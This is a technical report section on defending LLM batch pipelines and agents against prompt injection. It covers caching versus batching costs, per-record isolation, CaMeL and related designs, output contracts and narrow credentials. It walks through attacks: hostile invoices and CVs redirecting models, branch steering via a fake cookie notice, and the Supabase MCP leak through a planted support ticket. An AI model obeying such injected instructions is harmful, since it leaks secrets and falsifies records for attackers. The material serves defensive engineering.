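The invoice job has N = 10,000, r = 500 and P = 2,000. With one invoice per call, it sends 25 million tokens. Groups of five reduce that to 9 million, and groups of 20 reduce it to 6 million. No group size can reduce it below 5 million, because the invoices themselves total 5 million tokens.

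Prefix caching provides most of this saving without mixing records. The provider stores the processed instructions that open every prompt and charges less when a later call begins with the same text. If it charges a fraction c of the normal price for cached tokens, the cost in normal-price tokens becomes N(r + cP/b). According to Anthropic's *Claude Model Pricing* (2026), which took effect on August 31, c is 1/10 for Claude Opus 5, Sonnet 5 and Haiku 4.5 and 1/40 for Fable 5.1. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists that model's input price as $8 per million ordinary tokens and $0.20 per million cached tokens, also a ratio of 1/40.

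| Invoices per prompt | Input without caching | Cost at c = 1/10 | Cost at c = 1/40 | Benign invoices exposed if 1% are hostile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25 million | 7.0 million | 5.5 million | 0% |
| 5 | 9 million | 5.4 million | 5.1 million | 3.9% |
| 20 | 6 million | 5.1 million | 5.0 million | 17.4% |
| 50 | 5.4 million | 5.0 million | 5.0 million | 38.9% |

At Fable 5.2's prices, one month's input costs $200 with single calls and no caching, $44 with single calls and caching, and about $40 with caching and groups of 20. Output adds the same amount in every case, which is $40 for a million tokens if each result is 100 tokens long. With caching on, grouping saves about $4 out of $84.

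The calculation depends on nearly every call finding the instructions in the cache, so the fixed instructions must come first and the invoice last. *Strategies for Deploying AI Agents in Production at Scientific User Facilities* (2026) recommends the same order for agents, because changing text near the start of a prompt can prevent reuse of what follows. Writing to the cache also costs extra. Anthropic charges 25% more than the normal input price for an entry that lasts five minutes and double the normal price for one that lasts an hour. If half the calls miss a five-minute cache and must write it again, single calls at c = 1/10 cost the equivalent of 18.5 million tokens instead of 7 million. Some providers also don't cache instructions below a minimum length. The company should check the number of cached tokens on its first bill before deciding that single calls are cheap.

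Batch APIs offer a separate discount. Anthropic charges half price for batch requests on its own platform, and the discount applies to cached tokens too. The same price list shows no cache prices for batch processing of Claude on Amazon's Bedrock service, so a company using Bedrock may have to choose between caching and the batch discount. Teads had a similar problem with OpenAI, whose batch API didn't support caching for the cheap model Teads used.

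Grouping is still attractive when the instructions are much longer than the records. For the models that supported both discounts, Koralewski and colleagues found that groups of 20 cut costs by a further 52% to 57% after caching. In the invoice job, grouping can save at most 29% of the input cost at c = 1/10 and 9% at c = 1/40. Grouping can also save time, because caching barely changed the speed of Teads's job. With caching on, Claude Haiku 4.5 took 119 seconds per 1,000 titles one at a time and 50 seconds in groups of 20. At those rates, 10,000 records would take about 20 minutes one at a time and 8 minutes in groups, a difference that hardly matters for a monthly job.

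Caching has a small security risk of its own, since response times can reveal whether someone has already used a given text. But it doesn't put one invoice in the model's context while the model processes another.

### How many records a group exposes

The last column of the table gives the share of benign invoices that have at least one hostile neighbour. Suppose that a fraction q of the records are hostile and that the company groups them at random. A benign record has b − 1 neighbours, and all of them are benign with probability (1 − q)^(b − 1). The share exposed is therefore

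1 − (1 − q)^(b − 1).

With q = 1% and b = 20, this is 17.4%, or about 1,700 of the 9,900 benign invoices. The running example has only one hostile invoice, so groups of 20 expose 19 others.

The figure of 1% has some basis in practice. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening*, searched 196,682 real CVs for text that a computer can extract but a person can't see, and found hidden injections in about 1%. More than 90% of these contained only extra data, such as a list of skills, and no instructions. Applicants who hide a list of skills are trying to improve their own result, not change anyone else's. If only one record in 1,000 carries an instruction, groups of 20 expose 1.9% of benign records. However, the search covered only hidden text, so it didn't count instructions in plain sight, and invoices may attract different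 attackers from CVs.

The harm from sharing a prompt depends on how often an attack succeeds as well as how many records are exposed. If 1,700 benign invoices share a prompt with a hostile one, and the hostile one has a 1% chance of changing each benign result, the expected damage is 17 wrong results. At the 70% measured on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, it is about 1,200. The rate for current models is uncertain, so the damage could range from minor to severe. With one record in each call, the expected number of benign results changed is zero whatever the success rate.

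### Grouping when single calls cost too much

A company may still need to group records if its instructions are very long or its model doesn't support caching. It is then best to group them by source, so that each prompt contains records from only one sender. A hostile supplier can still change the results for its own invoices, but it could have done that by sending different invoices. It can't change a competitor's results or copy a competitor's prices into its own results through the prompt, which doesn't contain the competitor's text.

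The company has to identify the source from something the sender can't just type in, such as the account that uploaded the file or a verified email domain. The supplier name printed on the invoice isn't reliable, since an attacker could write a competitor's name there and join its group. Opening several accounts doesn't help a sender, because each account forms its own group. Each record from an unknown sender should be sent in a model call of its own, as should each record that contains text from several parties, such as a support ticket with a forwarded conversation.

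Grouping by source saves less when many sources send only one record. Suppose 2,000 suppliers send one invoice each and 500 suppliers send 16 each. With at most 20 invoices per prompt, the job needs 2,500 calls and 10 million input tokens without caching. That is close to the 9 million for random groups of five, but no prompt contains invoices from more than one supplier. For CVs, grouping by source usually means one CV per call, since most applicants send only one.

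If the company can't separate the sources, several weaker measures limit the damage:

- Keep groups small, and run records with a large financial effect on their own. A group of five puts four neighbours at risk, and a limit on the total value in each group also limits what a false result could cost.
- Assign records to groups and positions at random, using a method that senders can't predict. This doesn't reduce the number exposed, but it stops an attacker from choosing a particular neighbour or securing the first position.
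- Give every record an identifier and have code check that exactly one result comes back for each. Teads's code discards results with missing, repeated or invalid identifiers and retries those records individually. This catches lost and muddled answers but not a well-formed false one.
- Check each result against its own record. If the amount returned for invoice 18 doesn't appear in the text of invoice 18, code can reject it without knowing where it came from.

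Running the same group several times and taking a majority vote is a poor substitute for single-record calls. Koralewski and colleagues shuffled the items each time, which can correct errors caused by position. But a hostile record stays in the group in every round, so it can still determine the majority result. Three rounds also reduced the saving from 89% to 67%. Redrawing the groups for each round would help, because a benign record would rarely share a group with a hostile one twice. With 1% hostile records and groups of 20, this would still happen to about 8% of benign records in at least two of three rounds. Without caching, the three rounds would use 18 million input tokens and cost more than twice as much as single-record calls with cached tokens billed at a tenth of the normal price.

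Some tasks, such as ranking applicants, require a model to compare records, while others, such as extracting fields from an invoice, do not. When a model ranks applicants, one CV with an injected prompt can move up at the expense of the others, as *Prompt Injection in Automated Résumé Screening with Large Language Models* (2026) found.

### Agents that keep one session across records

Sending invoices one at a time doesn't separate them if they all go to the same agent session, because the earlier ones stay in the prompt. Unlike in a group, a hostile invoice can affect only the invoices after it, but there is no fixed limit on how many. In a session of 2,500 invoices, a hostile one at a random position has about 1,250 after it on average, compared with 19 other invoices in a group of 20.

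Companies have less reason to accept this risk than the risk of grouping, because reusing a session usually raises the cost. In a session of k invoices, the last call contains all k of them. Leaving out the model's own answers, the total input is

kP + rk(k + 1)/2.

Processing 100 invoices in one session takes about 2.7 million tokens, against 250,000 for 100 fresh calls. If cached tokens are a tenth of the price, the session costs as much as about 320,000 full-price tokens and the fresh calls as much as about 70,000. Pipelines usually keep a session because the agent software does so by default.

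That default suits work in which one step depends on another. *Context as a Resource* (2026) describes how details and warnings from one task carry over into others when an assistant handles unrelated tasks in a single session. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) compares the problem with one that arose on early computers when several programs shared a machine. Operating systems solved it by giving each running program its own memory. One program can pass a result to the next through a file or another explicit channel, but the second can't read everything the first had in memory.

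In May 2026, Pirch and colleagues reported on four open-source agents: OpenClaw, IronClaw, Nanobot and NemoClaw. In all four, successive tool calls shared the same context, so the output of one could influence the next. They found "no deliberate isolation policy" between calls, even in IronClaw, whose developers made security a main aim. Some old text disappeared when an agent summarised a long session, but only as a side effect of saving space. NemoClaw runs the whole agent inside a sandbox, which restricts what the agent can do to the computer but doesn't separate two records inside the agent.

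The study covered four general-purpose assistants that users can extend, and it left out coding agents and hosted products, so it doesn't establish that every agent works this way. But it shows that a company can't assume a product keeps records separate just because it has a sandbox or emphasizes security.

Pirch and colleagues suggest giving each tool call a fresh context with only the data it needs and defined channels for input and output. In a batch job, the equivalent is a new session for every record, which has to clear more than the conversation. *No Reset* (2026) tests agents on long sequences of coding tasks. It restores the code to the right starting point before each task but deliberately keeps the conversation, its summaries and the agent's home directory. An invoice job that cleared only its working files would also keep all three. If it cleared only the conversation, a hostile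 invoice could still affect later ones through a file the agent had saved.

Sometimes a later call needs information from earlier in the job. *Strategies for Deploying AI Agents in Production at Scientific User Facilities* describes software that keeps a structured record of the session and builds each prompt from selected fields instead of resending the history. Later calls can make mistakes if the record omits something they need. Invoice processing needs little earlier information. Code can store the invoice numbers it has seen and check for duplicates, and it can look up a supplier's usual account code in the company's own files. A free-text field that the model fills in would again give a compromised invoice a way to affect later ones.

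## Keeping the model that reads records from acting

Giving each invoice its own model call keeps the hostile one out of the other invoices' prompts, but it doesn't limit what a hijacked call can do. If that call can write to the ledger, it can still change the other 9,999 rows. The company therefore also has to separate reading from acting. The call that reads an invoice gets no tools or credentials and can only return an answer. The controller, which writes to the ledger and decides what happens next, never reads the invoice.

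### Privilege separation

This arrangement is a form of privilege separation. *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues, 2025) traces the idea to a 2003 paper on operating systems by Niels Provos, Markus Friedl and Peter Honeyman. In that design, a privileged parent process can use sensitive functions, while unprivileged child processes have to request them through a narrow interface. An attacker who takes over a child process can make only the requests that the interface allows.

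In the invoice job, the parent is the controller and the child is a quarantined model, which is a model call that reads untrusted text and has no tools. The interface between them is the answer the quarantined model returns, so the protection depends on what that answer can contain. If the answer can contain a sentence and the controller is also a model, that sentence may hijack the controller too.

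Beurer-Kellner and colleagues aim to make it impossible for untrusted text to trigger a harmful action once a model has read it. This means restricting the model's output as well as its tools, because output can leak data through a link or carry instructions to another model. Four of their six design patterns are useful for batch work. These four differ mainly in who or what decides the steps and in how much information from each record reaches the controller.

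### Map-reduce

The map-reduce pattern fits a batch job most directly:

1. The controller starts a separate quarantined call for each record.
2. Each call returns its result in a fixed format, such as a number or a yes-or-no answer.
3. Code checks the format and rejects anything else.
4. The reduce step combines the results that passed.

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues allow two kinds of reduce step. In the first, ordinary code combines the results using an operation that tolerates a few false ones. In the second, a model with tools combines them, provided that the results are in a format that cannot contain an injection.

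In their example of emailing the month's invoices to the accounting department, quarantined calls identify the invoices, and a second model does the reduce step by writing and sending the email. An engineer could easily undo this protection by letting the second model open the files, which would expose a model that can send email to any hostile text in them. File names are also a risk, because an attacker may be able to choose them. It is safer to give the second model only a count of the files and have code attach them.

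A second case is an assistant that finds tax documents on a computer and moves them to a folder. If the model works in a command shell, any file it reads can contain instructions to run commands. In the map-reduce version, one model call per file returns true or false, or a category from a fixed list, and the controller moves the file. A hostile file can then only get itself misfiled, though this could still do harm if another program trusts everything in that folder.

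The third case, CV screening, shows that a job can often rank records without a model comparing them. A model first writes the criteria from the job requirements. A separate call for each CV then extracts a few facts, such as years of experience and highest degree, or scores the CV on each criterion, and code sorts the results. An applicant can still inflate their own score and push someone else off the shortlist. But a hidden line telling the model to ignore everyone who worked for a certain company has no effect on other applicants' scores, because the call that reads it handles no other CV.

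Recruiters may also want to know why the top candidates did well. If one model summarises the best CVs together, a malicious CV could again affect what it writes about the others, and an attacker can tailor a CV to the public advertisement to get it into that group. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues suggest that a model write a template, such as "X has Y more years of experience than the others", without seeing the CVs. Code then fills in the values from separate calls. A hijacked call can still overstate its own candidate's experience, but it can't write the rest of the summary.

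### When a model has to plan the steps

Map-reduce works when engineers know the steps in advance. An assistant that receives a new request each time has to work out the steps, and the other three patterns let a model do this before it sees any untrusted text.

In plan-then-execute, the model commits to a list of actions and can't add to it later. If it is asked to send today's schedule to a manager, it plans to read the calendar and then email the manager. A hostile calendar entry can't add a third action or change the recipient, but it can change the body of the email. The protection is weaker when the planned tools are powerful. If the plan for sorting tax documents lets the model search for files and move them, an injection can make it search for confidential files and move them to a public drive.

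The dual-LLM pattern, which Simon Willison proposed in April 2023, uses a quarantined model to read documents and a second model as the controller. The controller can use a result without seeing it. For example, it asks the quarantined model to find an email address in a document and store it in the variable $VAR. It then requests an email to $VAR, and ordinary code fills in the address when it sends the message. A hostile document therefore can't pass instructions to the controller this way, but it can still make the quarantined model store the attacker's address. According to *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026), the original proposal also let the controller see some restricted outputs, such as a choice from a fixed set.

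#### CaMeL

Code-then-execute replaces the list of actions with a program. The best-known version is CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind introduced in March 2025. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes how it works. A controller model, which sees the user's request but no untrusted data, writes a program in a restricted form of Python. An interpreter runs the program, calls the tools and sends untrusted text to a quarantined model. The interpreter also labels every value with its source and who may read it. Before each tool call, a policy checks these labels and allows or blocks the call.

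The labels address the weakness in the dual-LLM pattern. If a hijacked call returns the attacker's address instead of the supplier's, the program still reaches the step that sends the email. But a policy can stop the interpreter from sending confidential prices to an address that came from an invoice.

A hijacked call can still return any false value that the policies allow. It can also influence which branch of the program runs, which Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) call branch steering in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*. They adapted CaMeL to an agent that operates a computer through its screen, and put a fake cookie notice inside an advertisement on a web page. The agent clicked on the notice and went to the attacker's site. The attacker didn't have to add a step to the program, because it already had a branch for closing cookie notices.

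#### What CaMeL costs

Researchers usually test these designs on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 ordinary tasks in office work, banking, travel and chat. *SecureClaw* (2026) ran an adapted version of CaMeL's released code on it. None of 629 attacks succeeded, but CaMeL completed only 29 of the 97 tasks when there was no attack. *Twin Agent* (Hu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) found a similarly low completion rate with Gemini 2.5 Flash, which completed 61.9% of tasks without protection and 30.9% with CaMeL. It gave CaMeL three attempts to produce a working program instead of the usual ten, and it reports that the original CaMeL paper's figure was about 35%.

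CaMeL reduces task completion less for stronger models. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on 112 industrial maintenance tasks. CaMeL reduced the completion rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points, but by only 13.4 points for the two strongest models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5. Stronger models may also need the protection less. In a second test, on a version of AgentDojo with several cooperating agents, GPT-5.5 resisted all 949 attacks without CaMeL.

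Those attacks were fixed in advance, which makes a perfect score less impressive. In *AutoDojo*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) built an attacker that rewrites its text after learning which versions worked. A filter called PIGuard blocked every fixed attack on an agent running GPT-4o mini, but the adaptive attacker succeeded 28.0% of the time. Some defences that restrict the agent's actions held up much better.

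CaMeL's protection also depends on how engineers implement it. *INFUSE* (2026) tested its own adaptation of CaMeL on agents that work through a command shell and found no clear reduction in successful attacks across five models. That result applies only to the adaptation, but Peters-Gill and colleagues acknowledge a flaw in the original. Its interpreter can lose track of indirect influence. For example, if a program sets a variable to 1 only when an invoice mentions a discount, the variable depends on the invoice even though the program copied no text into it.

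Microsoft's FIDES is less rigid than CaMeL because its controller chooses one action at a time while the system hides untrusted results from it. Costa, Köpf and colleagues report in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025) that FIDES stopped every AgentDojo attack when its policies were on. With the policies off, some attacks succeeded, so hiding text from the controller was not enough. Hiding the text reduced the number of completed tasks by 6.3% compared with a basic agent.

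CaMeLoT, an extension of CaMeL, checks the whole program before any tool runs. It converts the program into a diagram of all the paths execution could take, and a model checker searches every path for a violation of a given rule. If it finds one, the controller can use the offending path to repair the program. The method simplifies loops, so it sometimes rejects a safe program. An assistant would need this check for each new request, whereas a batch job could check one program and use it for all 10,000 invoices. For instance, the company could confirm that no path writes to the ledger before the duplicate check.

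### Output contracts

An output contract lists the fields that a quarantined model may return and the values that each may take. Four kinds of field leave no room for an instruction:

- A boolean is true or false.
- An enumeration is a choice from a fixed list, such as 40 account codes.
- A bounded number has a minimum and a maximum.
- A checked identifier must match an entry in the company's own list, such as an open purchase order.

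Many model providers can enforce the format through constrained decoding. At each step, the server allows only tokens that keep the answer in that format, so a hijacked model can't add a paragraph after the account code, though it can still choose the wrong code. The company's software should check the answer again, because constrained decoding can't check whether a purchase order is open.

Jacob and colleagues tested contracts made of numbers, booleans and enumerations in three agents. The shopping agent's quarantined model reduced each product review to two scores from 0 to 10, one for how strongly the review supported the product and one for its relevance. The controller saw the median scores and the number of reviews. The calendar agent's quarantined model turned emails into a list of time slots. The bug-fixing agent's quarantined model turned a bug report into a category and a list of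 suspicious code locations, given as file and line numbers.

| Agent | Tasks completed without contract | Tasks completed with contract | Attacks succeeding without contract | Attacks succeeding with contract |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping (GPT-4o) | 21.8% | 22.4% | 31.7% | 0% |
| Calendar (GPT-4o) | 90.0% | 91.0% | 63.0% | 0% |
| Bug fixing (GPT-5.2) | 68.3% | 45.0% | 98.9% | 0% |

The contract did not reduce performance where a few values could replace the text. It reduced performance substantially on bug reports, because their explanations help an agent find the fault. The zeros cover only injected instructions, not false information. A hostile review can still give its product a score of 10, and a hostile bug report can still point to the wrong file.

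#### Why one free-text field is enough

An answer can match its schema, the formal description of its fields and types, and still be unsafe. If the schema allows a "notes" field of up to 200 words, an answer with a valid amount and account code can pass every check while the notes contain a new attack on the next model.

Peters-Gill and colleagues demonstrated this with three agents, each protected by its own copy of CaMeL. One read a database of job applicants, one coordinated the work and one sent messages. The user asked them to summarize the applicants and send the summary to Julie on Slack. The database contained a planted instruction to email the data to an outside address. The first two agents followed their programs correctly, but the coordinator pasted the summary into its request to the messaging agent. The messaging agent's controller treated the whole request as trusted and wrote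 a program that sent the data to both Julie and the attacker.

The remedy was to send the instruction and the data separately. The receiving controller gets a fixed instruction, such as "send the provided content to the recipient", while code passes the content in a variable that the controller can't read. The interpreter rejects any instruction that depends on a tool's output. In the tests with several agents, the average success rate of attacks was 12.9% without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL before this change, and zero after it.

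Even a field without free text can do harm if the controller uses it for the wrong purpose. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents*, notes that a schema checks names and types but not whether the source had the authority to set a value. An error log may supply the failed file's path, but the controller shouldn't use it to determine whether someone has approved a change. His system therefore ties each value from untrusted text to one destination field. In the invoice job, the invoice can supply the amount due but not the approval status. In 400 test runs with a coding agent, the system let no unauthorised action through, and the agent completed 231 of the tasks safely.

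#### How much an answer can carry

The capacity of a field limits how much an attacker can send through it. A field with k possible values carries at most log₂ k bits, where one bit is enough to answer one yes-or-no question. A choice among 8 categories carries 3 bits, and a choice among 40 account codes carries 5.3. If each word of a comment can be any of 10,000 words, a 200-word comment carries up to

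200 × log₂ 10,000 ≈ 2,658 bits,

which leaves plenty of room for a new set of instructions.

Lists also need a length limit. A list of 100 numbers between 0 and 127 carries 700 bits, enough to spell out a sentence in character codes, so Jacob and colleagues cap list length. A list of results from many records is less dangerous, because each sender controls only a small part. If the reduce step receives one 3-bit category from each of 10,000 invoices, a supplier with one invoice controls 3 of the 30,000 bits.

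Capacity is a poor measure of financial harm, however. A field called "approved" carries one bit and could release a payment of $50,000.

#### Twin Agent and short hints

In Twin Agent, which Hu and colleagues introduced in July 2026, an Explore Agent reads the untrusted material but can't take privileged actions, while a Safe Agent acts without ever seeing that material. Before each action, the Explore Agent checks the Safe Agent's progress and may send it a free-text hint of at most 100 characters, or 200 on AgentDojo. A detector screens each hint. The design depends on the assumption that a very short text can rarely both pass the detector and hijack a strong model.

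| Test | Design | Tasks completed | Attacks succeeding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bug fixing (GPT-5.2) | No protection | 61.2% | 97.0% |
| | No communication between agents | 0% | 0% |
| | Twin Agent | 62.5% | 0% |
| AgentDojo (Gemini 2.5 Flash) | No protection | 61.9% | 41.5% |
| | CaMeL | 30.9% | 0% |
| | Twin Agent | 62.9% | 0.1% |

The averages don't show that completion fell from 90.5% to 66.7% on AgentDojo's chat tasks while rising in the other three groups.

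Hu and colleagues then tried a stronger attack on the bug-fixing agent. They used a model to refine malicious hints over 100 rounds and added text to the bug report telling the Explore Agent to copy one of them. In a separate test, the Explore Agent copied the hint every time. In the full runs, malicious hints got past the detector in 57 of 232 cases, and the Safe Agent carried out the attack in 11 of the 232 (4.7%). When they repeated those 11 cases five times each, the attack failed in all 55 runs, so chance seems to have played a large part in the original successes.

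A chance of that size matters in a large batch. If 100 hostile records each succeeded independently with probability 4.7%, at least one would almost certainly get through. Twin Agent also cost about twice as much per task as the unprotected agent. For an invoice job, where five short fields can hold all the ledger data, hints add cost and risk for no benefit. They are more useful for records such as bug reports, where strict contracts lose too much information.

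### Whether separation costs less in batch work

Separation will probably have fewer drawbacks in a batch job than in an assistant. In tests by Peters-Gill and colleagues, CaMeL's agents failed ordinary tasks mostly because the controller had fixed its plan before seeing data that required another step. The invoice job takes the same steps for almost every record, so engineers can write those steps once, test them on last month's invoices and use ordinary code as the controller. An injection can't give that code new instructions, and the job doesn't need a second model call.

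A definition from Costa and colleagues makes this claim more exact. They call a task data independent if one fixed sequence of tool calls and one final response solve it whatever the data contains. The invoice job is data dependent, because the call that writes to the ledger must include the invoice's amount. But the data changes only the values in that call, not the order of the steps. Code can copy an amount into the right field without interpreting it, so the drawbacks of separation depend mainly on whether the data has to change the steps.

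Ma and colleagues divided tasks into three kinds. In the first, the user gives the action and all its details. In the second, the user gives the action but the data supplies details, as in "record the amount on this invoice". In the third, the data determines the action, as in "deal with whatever this email asks for". Attacks succeeded far more often on the third kind.

These results support the claim, but none of the studies measured a batch pipeline, so the size of the benefit there is unknown. Designing the contract also takes work. Jacob and colleagues needed a lot of testing to settle on one for bug reports.

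#### Records that need different follow-up

Some invoices don't fit the standard steps. They may lack a purchase order number, include a dispute over an earlier payment, or turn out to be reminders rather than invoices. The quarantined model can choose from a fixed list of follow-ups, which code then carries out.

Branch steering applies here because a hostile invoice can trigger any follow-up on the list, so each follow-up has to be safe even when the wrong record triggers it. Sending the supplier a standard request for a missing number is safe because the supplier gains nothing by triggering it, but issuing a refund is not. A person can handle rare cases, but if 2% of invoices need review, reviewers get 200 a month, and an attacker could add more to overload them.

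The savings largely disappear when each record needs its own investigation. A bug-fixing agent has to read code, run tests and revise its approach, and no engineer can list all those steps in advance. Foerster and colleagues tested whether a model could do so for tasks in office software, image-editing software and a web browser. The resulting programs averaged 213 lines and 40 branches, compared with 52 lines and 4 branches for AgentDojo, and about half of each program was fallback steps that didn't run. Even so, the protected agent kept at most 57% of the performance of the strongest unprotected models.

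Fixing the steps in advance can also cause ordinary errors. In some of the industrial maintenance tests, an agent couldn't find data for the requested machine or dates and returned data for a similar one, and the controller's program continued without detecting the substitution. An invoice job could make the same mistake if a model returned the previous month's balance instead of the new charge, so code should check that the values belong to the right record and period.

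#### Tasks whose product is free text

Translating documents, summarising complaints and drafting replies to support tickets all require free-text output. A contract can limit the length of that text but can't remove the risk, so the company has to control where the text goes.

Code can store or deliver the reading model's output without letting a model with tools read it. Sending a drafted reply only to the person who wrote the ticket is fairly safe, because an attacker's text then goes back to the attacker. That protection fails if the call that drafts the reply also includes other customers' data. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues note that a hijacked model can hide data in invisible characters. A reply can also leak data through an image that loads from an attacker's web address. The company should therefore remove invisible characters and show the reply as plain text without images or links.

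A summary for staff is riskier because it can mislead the people who read it. Santos-Grueiro stresses that it also becomes untrusted input again whenever another model reads it. Storing the summary in the company's own database doesn't make it trustworthy.

#### Use in production

Most of the evidence for these designs comes from benchmarks, not live systems. The closest examples from live systems are Teads's ad tagging, where code checks the model's answers before another program uses them, and OpenAI's redesigned labelling of Codex issues. Neither shows how often the separation has stopped an attack in normal use.

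In December 2025, Summers, Mohammed and Wu wrote in *Please Don't Kill My Vibe* that companies had not yet deployed agents at scale. They gave invoice processing as an example of work where a wrong change to a database has real consequences. Agents have spread since then, and they were describing agents that act on their own, not pipelines in which a model only extracts fields.

### Data-flow policies in the database

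The company can also have the database enforce part of the separation, so that it applies to every program that uses the data. An ordinary access rule determines who may read a table. A data-flow policy also considers which rows contributed to a result and how the program would use that result.

Summers and colleagues built a prototype called FlowGuard, which guards against injection by giving each row a "sanitized" field. The field is false when a user or an agent first writes the row, and an approved check, such as a pattern match or a human review, changes it to true. FlowGuard adds a policy to each query that removes any result that depends on an unsanitized row. A model that queries product descriptions therefore receives only those that have passed a check.

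The same method can control how a record moves through a process. A policy could let an invoice go from "extracted" to "checked" and from "checked" to "approved", but not straight from "extracted" to "approved". If a faulty program tried to skip a step, the database would leave the row unchanged.

In tests on a standard set of database queries, FlowGuard added almost no time to most of them. Its overhead was at least ten times lower than that of two alternatives that recorded the source of every result. The tests measured speed with one simple policy and included no prompt injection attacks.

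The policy depends on the check that marks a row as sanitised. If the check tests only the length of a note, a short injection will pass. The example policy also removes a result if any row behind it is unsanitised, so one unsanitised invoice could remove the whole monthly total. The query should leave out unsanitised invoices before computing the total, and the report should state how many it left out.

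### The invoice job redesigned

The company can replace the naive design with one that makes a quarantined call for each invoice and uses ordinary code as the controller. The output contract has five fields.

| Field | Allowed values | Capacity |
|---|---|---|
| Invoice number | 1 to 12 capital letters, digits or hyphens | 62.5 bits |
| Date | One of the past 90 days | 6.5 bits |
| Amount | 1 to 5,000,000 cents | 22.3 bits |
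| Account code | One of 40 codes | 5.3 bits |
| Status | Complete, unreadable or needs review | 1.6 bits |

The five fields together carry about 98 bits, compared with 2,658 for the 200-word comment. Most of that capacity is in the invoice number, which has to accept any supplier's numbering system. Twelve characters are enough for a short command such as "APPROVE-ALL", so no later model should see the invoice number.

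The contract has no fields for the supplier's identity, bank account, or notes. Code takes the identity from the account that uploaded the invoice or from a verified email domain, and the bank account from the company's supplier file. A request to change the bank account goes through a separate process in which a person contacts the supplier.

The job then runs as follows:

1. Code sends the instructions and one invoice to a model call without tools and limits the length of the answer.
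2. Code checks every field against the contract and rejects any extra fields. If the answer fails, code tries once more with a new call and then sends the original invoice to a person. It doesn't ask another model to repair the rejected answer, which may contain an injection.
3. Code checks that the invoice number and the amount appear in the invoice, and looks for an earlier invoice with the same supplier and number.
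4. Code writes one ledger row, which it chooses by the record's place in the job and not by anything in the answer.
5. Code adds up the amounts for each account code and gives only those totals to the model that drafts the summary. If the summary has to name a supplier, the model writes a placeholder and code inserts the name afterwards.

The hostile invoice can still falsify its own entry in several ways:

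- It can change its amount to anything up to $50,000. A supplier could print a false amount anyway, but hidden text can make the ledger show $10,000 while a person looking at the page sees $1,000. The check in step 3 doesn't catch this, because the hidden text contains the larger figure. Comparing the amount with the purchase order would catch it, and so would reading the text from an image of the page, where white type on white doesn't show.
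- It can change its date, which could move the cost into another tax period or bring the payment forward.
- It can give a slightly different invoice number, so that the company pays for the same delivery twice.
- It can choose the wrong account code and so receive the wrong tax treatment.
- It can report its status as complete to avoid a review. Code should therefore send large or unusual amounts to a person whatever the status is.

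A compromised invoice's amount and account code also affect the totals, and through them the summary. A false amount can raise a total by up to $50,000, and a false account code can move the amount from one total to another. The limit on a single invoice doesn't prevent a supplier from sending several.

The hostile invoice can no longer use the model to change another supplier's row, send an email or plant an example for next month. An error in the controller's code is still a risk. If step 4 picked the wrong row, the database would accept the change as long as the code's credential covered the whole ledger.

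## Giving each record its own narrow credentials

In the redesigned invoice job, only code writes to the ledger, but that code still uses one credential for all 10,000 rows. The credential belongs to a service account, which is an account for a program instead of a person. Companies often give a whole batch job one service account with access to everything the job might need, because that takes less work than finding out what each step needs.

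A separate, narrow credential for each invoice limits what a bug or a hijacked step can change. The step that handles invoice 17 can change only row 17, so if a bug directs the change to row 18, the database rejects it. This works only if each invoice is also handled in a separate step. A worker that handles 50 invoices at once needs a credential that covers all 50 rows.

### The Supabase demonstration

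Supabase provides databases for app developers. In 2025 it published a server for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way to connect models to tools, so that coding assistants could query a developer's database. The security firm General Analysis then showed how a support ticket could make an assistant leak that database.

Willison (2025), in *Supabase MCP can leak your entire SQL database*, describes an attack that begins when a developer asks the coding assistant Cursor to list the latest support tickets. One ticket, written by the attacker, contains an instruction to read a private table called "integration_tokens" and add its contents to the ticket as a new message. Cursor connects to the database through the "service_role" role, which bypasses row-level security, the database feature that checks which rows each user may see or change. The database therefore lets Cursor read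 the table and post the message, and the attacker finds the secrets in their own ticket.

The assistant had far more access than the people who normally handled tickets. According to Pomerium's *When AI Has Root*, a customer could create only their own ticket and messages, and a human support worker could read and answer tickets but not open sensitive tables. The assistant could run any command on any table. If it had connected with the support worker's role, the same injection could still have hijacked it, but the database would have blocked it from reading the secrets. The assistant was a confused deputy, and the theft depended on the authority the developer had given it.

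A Supabase engineer replied on Hacker News in July 2025 that the company now recommended read-only access and wrapped query results in text discouraging the model from following instructions inside them. The engineer said the published attacks no longer worked but called these measures mitigations, not a complete fix. In September, Supabase's *Defense in Depth for MCP Servers* (2025) stated that no customer had reported a leak through MCP. It also denied that MCP bypasses row-level security, but acknowledged that the server may run with higher privileges, as it did here.

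The two accounts of row-level security are compatible because the database enforced its rules, but the rules exempt the service role. A company can therefore write correct rules for every table and still get no protection if its job connects through an exempt role.

Read-only access would have stopped this theft, since the assistant sent the data out by writing it into a ticket. It wouldn't stop a leak through another outlet, such as email. Supabase's main advice was never to connect an agent to production data, which suits a developer testing an app. The invoice job has to use production data, so it needs something closer to the access tokens Supabase was planning, which would be limited to particular tools and data.

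### Sessions, row rules and separate identities

Companies can narrow credentials considerably with features that their cloud services and databases already have. Cloud providers issue temporary credentials for a role, which is a named set of permissions. On Amazon's cloud service, AWS, the program that requests the credential can attach a session policy, a second list of permissions that applies to that session alone. If R is the set of actions that the role allows and S is the set that the session policy allows, the session can perform only the actions in both sets:

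R ∩ S.

Suppose the role can read every invoice file but do nothing else, and the session policy allows reading file 4711 and making payments. The session can only read file 4711, because the role doesn't have permission to make payments. A badly written session policy may leave the session with all of the role's permissions, but it can't add any.

These credentials have practical limits. An AWS session of this kind lasts at least 15 minutes, and each one requires a request to the provider. If each request takes 50 milliseconds, 10,000 sequential requests take more than eight minutes, although parallel workers would shorten that. Session policies also suit files better than database rows, because a policy can name each invoice file separately, while an ordinary database holds thousands of rows in one table.

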